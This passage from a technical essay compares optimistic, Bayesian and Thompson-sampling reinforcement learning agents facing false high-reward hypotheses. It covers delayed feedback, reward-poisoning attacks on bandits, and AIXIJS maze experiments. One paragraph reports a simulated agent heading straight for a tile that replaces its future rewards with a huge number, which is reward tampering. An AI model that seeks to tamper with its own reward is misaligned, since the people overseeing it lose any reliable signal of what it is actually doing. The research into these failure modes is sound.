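The optimistic agent gets no evidence against its choice until the first result arrives, so it repeats the same mistake throughout the delay. With a delay of 100, it loses 50 reward. Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step usually draws "plain" during the delay and loses only about 3. If it instead keeps to 29-step plans, it loses about 17.

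This protection depends on the low weight of "rich". At a weight of 0.5, Thompson sampling with new draws would pull the worthless lever about 50 times during a delay of 100. If "rich" is true, the same random draws make Thompson sampling with a weight of 0.05 lose about 57 before it learns that the right lever is better, while the optimist loses nothing.

A hypothesis that predicts a reward only after many steps has an effect similar to delayed feedback, because nothing contradicts it until then. In both cases the optimistic agent keeps making the same choice. With delayed feedback, a single pull is eventually enough to refute the hypothesis, but a predicted reward may depend on an unbroken series of actions. A Thompson sampling agent that often draws a new hypothesis limits the damage from a delay but, as we saw with the buttons, would almost never complete such a series.

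### Altered rewards

In the earlier sections, the agent's observations were correct but some of its hypotheses were false. Research on attacks against bandit algorithms examines what happens when someone falsifies the observations. The agent may then reject a true hypothesis because it conflicts with them.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees which lever the agent pulls and can change the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker faces either an optimistic agent that uses upper confidence bounds or an agent that usually pulls the lever that looks best but sometimes picks one at random. The attacker can make either agent pull a chosen lever nearly every time, while the total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls.

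The attacker can keep its total changes small by lowering the rewards of the other levers. The agent soon pulls those levers only occasionally, to check them, and the attacker has to alter the rewards only on those pulls. Making the chosen lever look better would require much larger changes in total. In the example from the section on noise, the second lever pays with probability 0.4, and a false hypothesis puts this at 0.99. To stop the false hypothesis from becoming less probable relative to the true one, the lever must appear to pay on about 82 per cent of pulls. The attacker would have to turn a failure into a success on about 42 per cent of all pulls for as long as the agent kept pulling. It is easier to keep an agent away from a good option than to keep it at a bad one, as with the false threats and promises in the section on Optimistic AIXI.

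Thompson sampling is also vulnerable to data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) includes it among the algorithms attacked, and describes an attack that works even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the agent uses.

The two methods can differ in how they recover from a short attack, depending on the details. If all hypotheses are deterministic, one altered reward makes both agents reject the true hypothesis for good. With the noisy levers, an attacker could make the first six pulls of the second lever look successful, which takes 3.6 changes on average. An optimist that permanently drops hypotheses at a cutoff of 0.01 then discards the true hypothesis, as it would after six lucky pulls, and may keep pulling the worse lever forever. A Thompson sampling agent that started with equal weight on both hypotheses still gives the true one a small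 probability. Two failures after the attack make the true hypothesis about 16 times more probable than the false one.

A false hypothesis can arise without an attacker, and uncorrupted observations usually refute it once the agent tests it. We therefore can't use how much manipulation an attack requires to estimate how long a hypothesis that promises too much reward will go unrefuted. The attacks do show that a permanent cutoff is risky when the agent can't trust its data.

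### General agents in a maze

For general agents, the main experiments use AIXIJS, a program by Aslanides that runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare several of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Other steps give a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. The agent can see only which neighbouring tiles are walls, so it has to stand on a tile to find out whether the dispenser is there.

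The agent knows the maze but not where the dispenser is. Its class has one hypothesis for each tile, all with equal weight. In the standard setting, it plans six steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision and a discount factor of 0.99. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

Thompson sampling did clearly worse than the Bayesian agent. In a similar experiment in Aslanides's thesis, none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. First, the agent walks to the tile it has drawn and waits there for the rest of its plan, although four steps without reward are enough to rule out the tile with more than 99 per cent confidence. Second, it often draws a tile more than six steps away, which is too far for its planner to find any reward, so the agent does nothing useful. The Bayesian agent always has some reason to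 look at new tiles nearby.

The second problem should get worse on a larger grid. Ignoring walls, only 28 tiles are within six steps of a corner, which is 28 per cent of a 10 by 10 grid but 7 per cent of a 20 by 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with Inq and BayesExp on both sizes. The three agents performed similarly on the small grid, but Thompson sampling fell behind on the large one, which they also attribute to the limited planning horizon.

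These results therefore depend partly on the planner. Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis at a time, which takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per decision and a horizon of ten steps, the gap between them shrank.

None of these experiments included an optimistic agent like Sunehag and Hutter's. The survey by Aslanides and colleagues mentions optimism but doesn't test it, and the thesis leaves how to implement optimistic AIXI to future work. We estimate that in this maze, an optimist with a likelihood cutoff of 0.01 would always prefer the nearest tile it had not ruled out. It would spend four steps on each tile, because $0.25^4$ is the first power of 0.25 below the cutoff, so it would check at most 50 tiles in 200 steps.

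The agent in the thesis closest to an optimist is a Q-learning agent that starts with an estimated value of 100 for every action. It did worse than Thompson sampling, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. The agent treats tiles with the same surrounding walls as the same state, so it has at most 16 states for the entire maze. When it receives less reward than estimated in one dead end, it also lowers its estimates for every other dead end of the same shape. An optimistic agent that distinguished complete histories would not have this problem, so the comparison provides little evidence about optimism in general.

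Aslanides does record a case of capture, but the agent was not an optimist. The MDL (minimum description length) agent acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't refuted. Here, that hypothesis placed the dispenser on the agent's starting tile. Because the dispenser sometimes fails, a step without reward could not fully refute the hypothesis, but each one cut its weight relative to the others by three quarters. After ten steps the false hypothesis was about a million times less likely than its rivals, yet the agent stayed on the tile for the entire run. With a cutoff of 0.01, it would have left after four steps. Without one, it would leave only when the weight became too small for the computer to store, after roughly 535 steps. When Aslanides made the dispenser give reward every time, the same agent did much better than the Bayesian one with equal weights.

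He also gave the Bayesian agent a false belief about traps, based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The agent began in a corner and assigned a high probability to traps on the neighbouring tiles, where it would lose 5 per step forever. It lost only 1 per step by waiting, so it stayed in the corner and never learned that there were no traps. An optimist would have left if it still had one plausible hypothesis with a safe path to the dispenser.

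In another test, the promise of huge reward was true, because one tile let the agent replace all its future rewards with a number of about $10^{16}$. The Bayesian agent looked for the dispenser as usual until this tile was within its planning horizon of six steps, and then went straight to the tile. The short horizon delayed the agent's tampering, as in the calculations of the previous section.

These comparisons call for caution, because two agents that seek unpredictable observations rather than reward earned more reward than the Bayesian agent. Aslanides had expected no agent to beat the Bayesian agent and couldn't explain the result, though he considered a bug. But a Bayes-optimal agent is best only on average over the environments in its prior. He ran every agent in the same maze, with the dispenser hidden in a corner, so even a perfect implementation could have earned less reward there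 than the other two.

### A direct test

AIXIJS stores the weight of each hypothesis as a number, so a researcher could add a hypothesis that promises too much reward and choose its weight. The simplest test would use the two levers, with "plain" as the truth and "rich" as the added hypothesis. It would compare a Bayes-optimal agent, an optimist, and two versions of Thompson sampling, one with long plans and one that draws a new hypothesis at every step. The agents should compute their plans exactly, so that a weak planner doesn't distort the comparison as it did in the maze.

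We can already predict the results of this simple version. The next table shows the probability that each agent pulls the worthless lever at least once, with a discount factor of 0.99 and six-step plans for Thompson sampling.

| Weight of "rich" | Bayes-optimal | Optimist | Thompson sampling, 200 steps | Thompson sampling, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 82% | nearly 100% |
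| 0.005 | 0% | 100% | 15% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0005 | 0% | 100% | 1.6% | 57% |

Whether an experiment detects capture depends heavily on the length and number of its runs. At a weight of 0.0005, an experiment with 50 runs of 200 steps has a 44 per cent chance of recording no capture for Thompson sampling, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that Thompson sampling is immune. A thousand such runs would produce about 16 captures.

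The test would be more informative in cases where the outcome is harder to calculate. The researcher could add noise, include many hypotheses that falsely promise high reward, delay the promised reward or put a trap behind it. The test should also include an optimistic agent with a cutoff on posterior weight.

In larger environments, an agent may also take the recommended action for other reasons. Each run therefore needs a control run with the same random numbers but without the planted hypothesis. Only actions that differ between the two runs should count as effects of the planted hypothesis. For each capture, the researcher would record how long it lasted and how much reward the agent lost, with and without discounting.

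The researcher should then repeat all the runs with the planted hypothesis true. An agent that never acts on improbable predictions of high reward would score perfectly in the first set of runs, and only the second set would show how much reward it misses.
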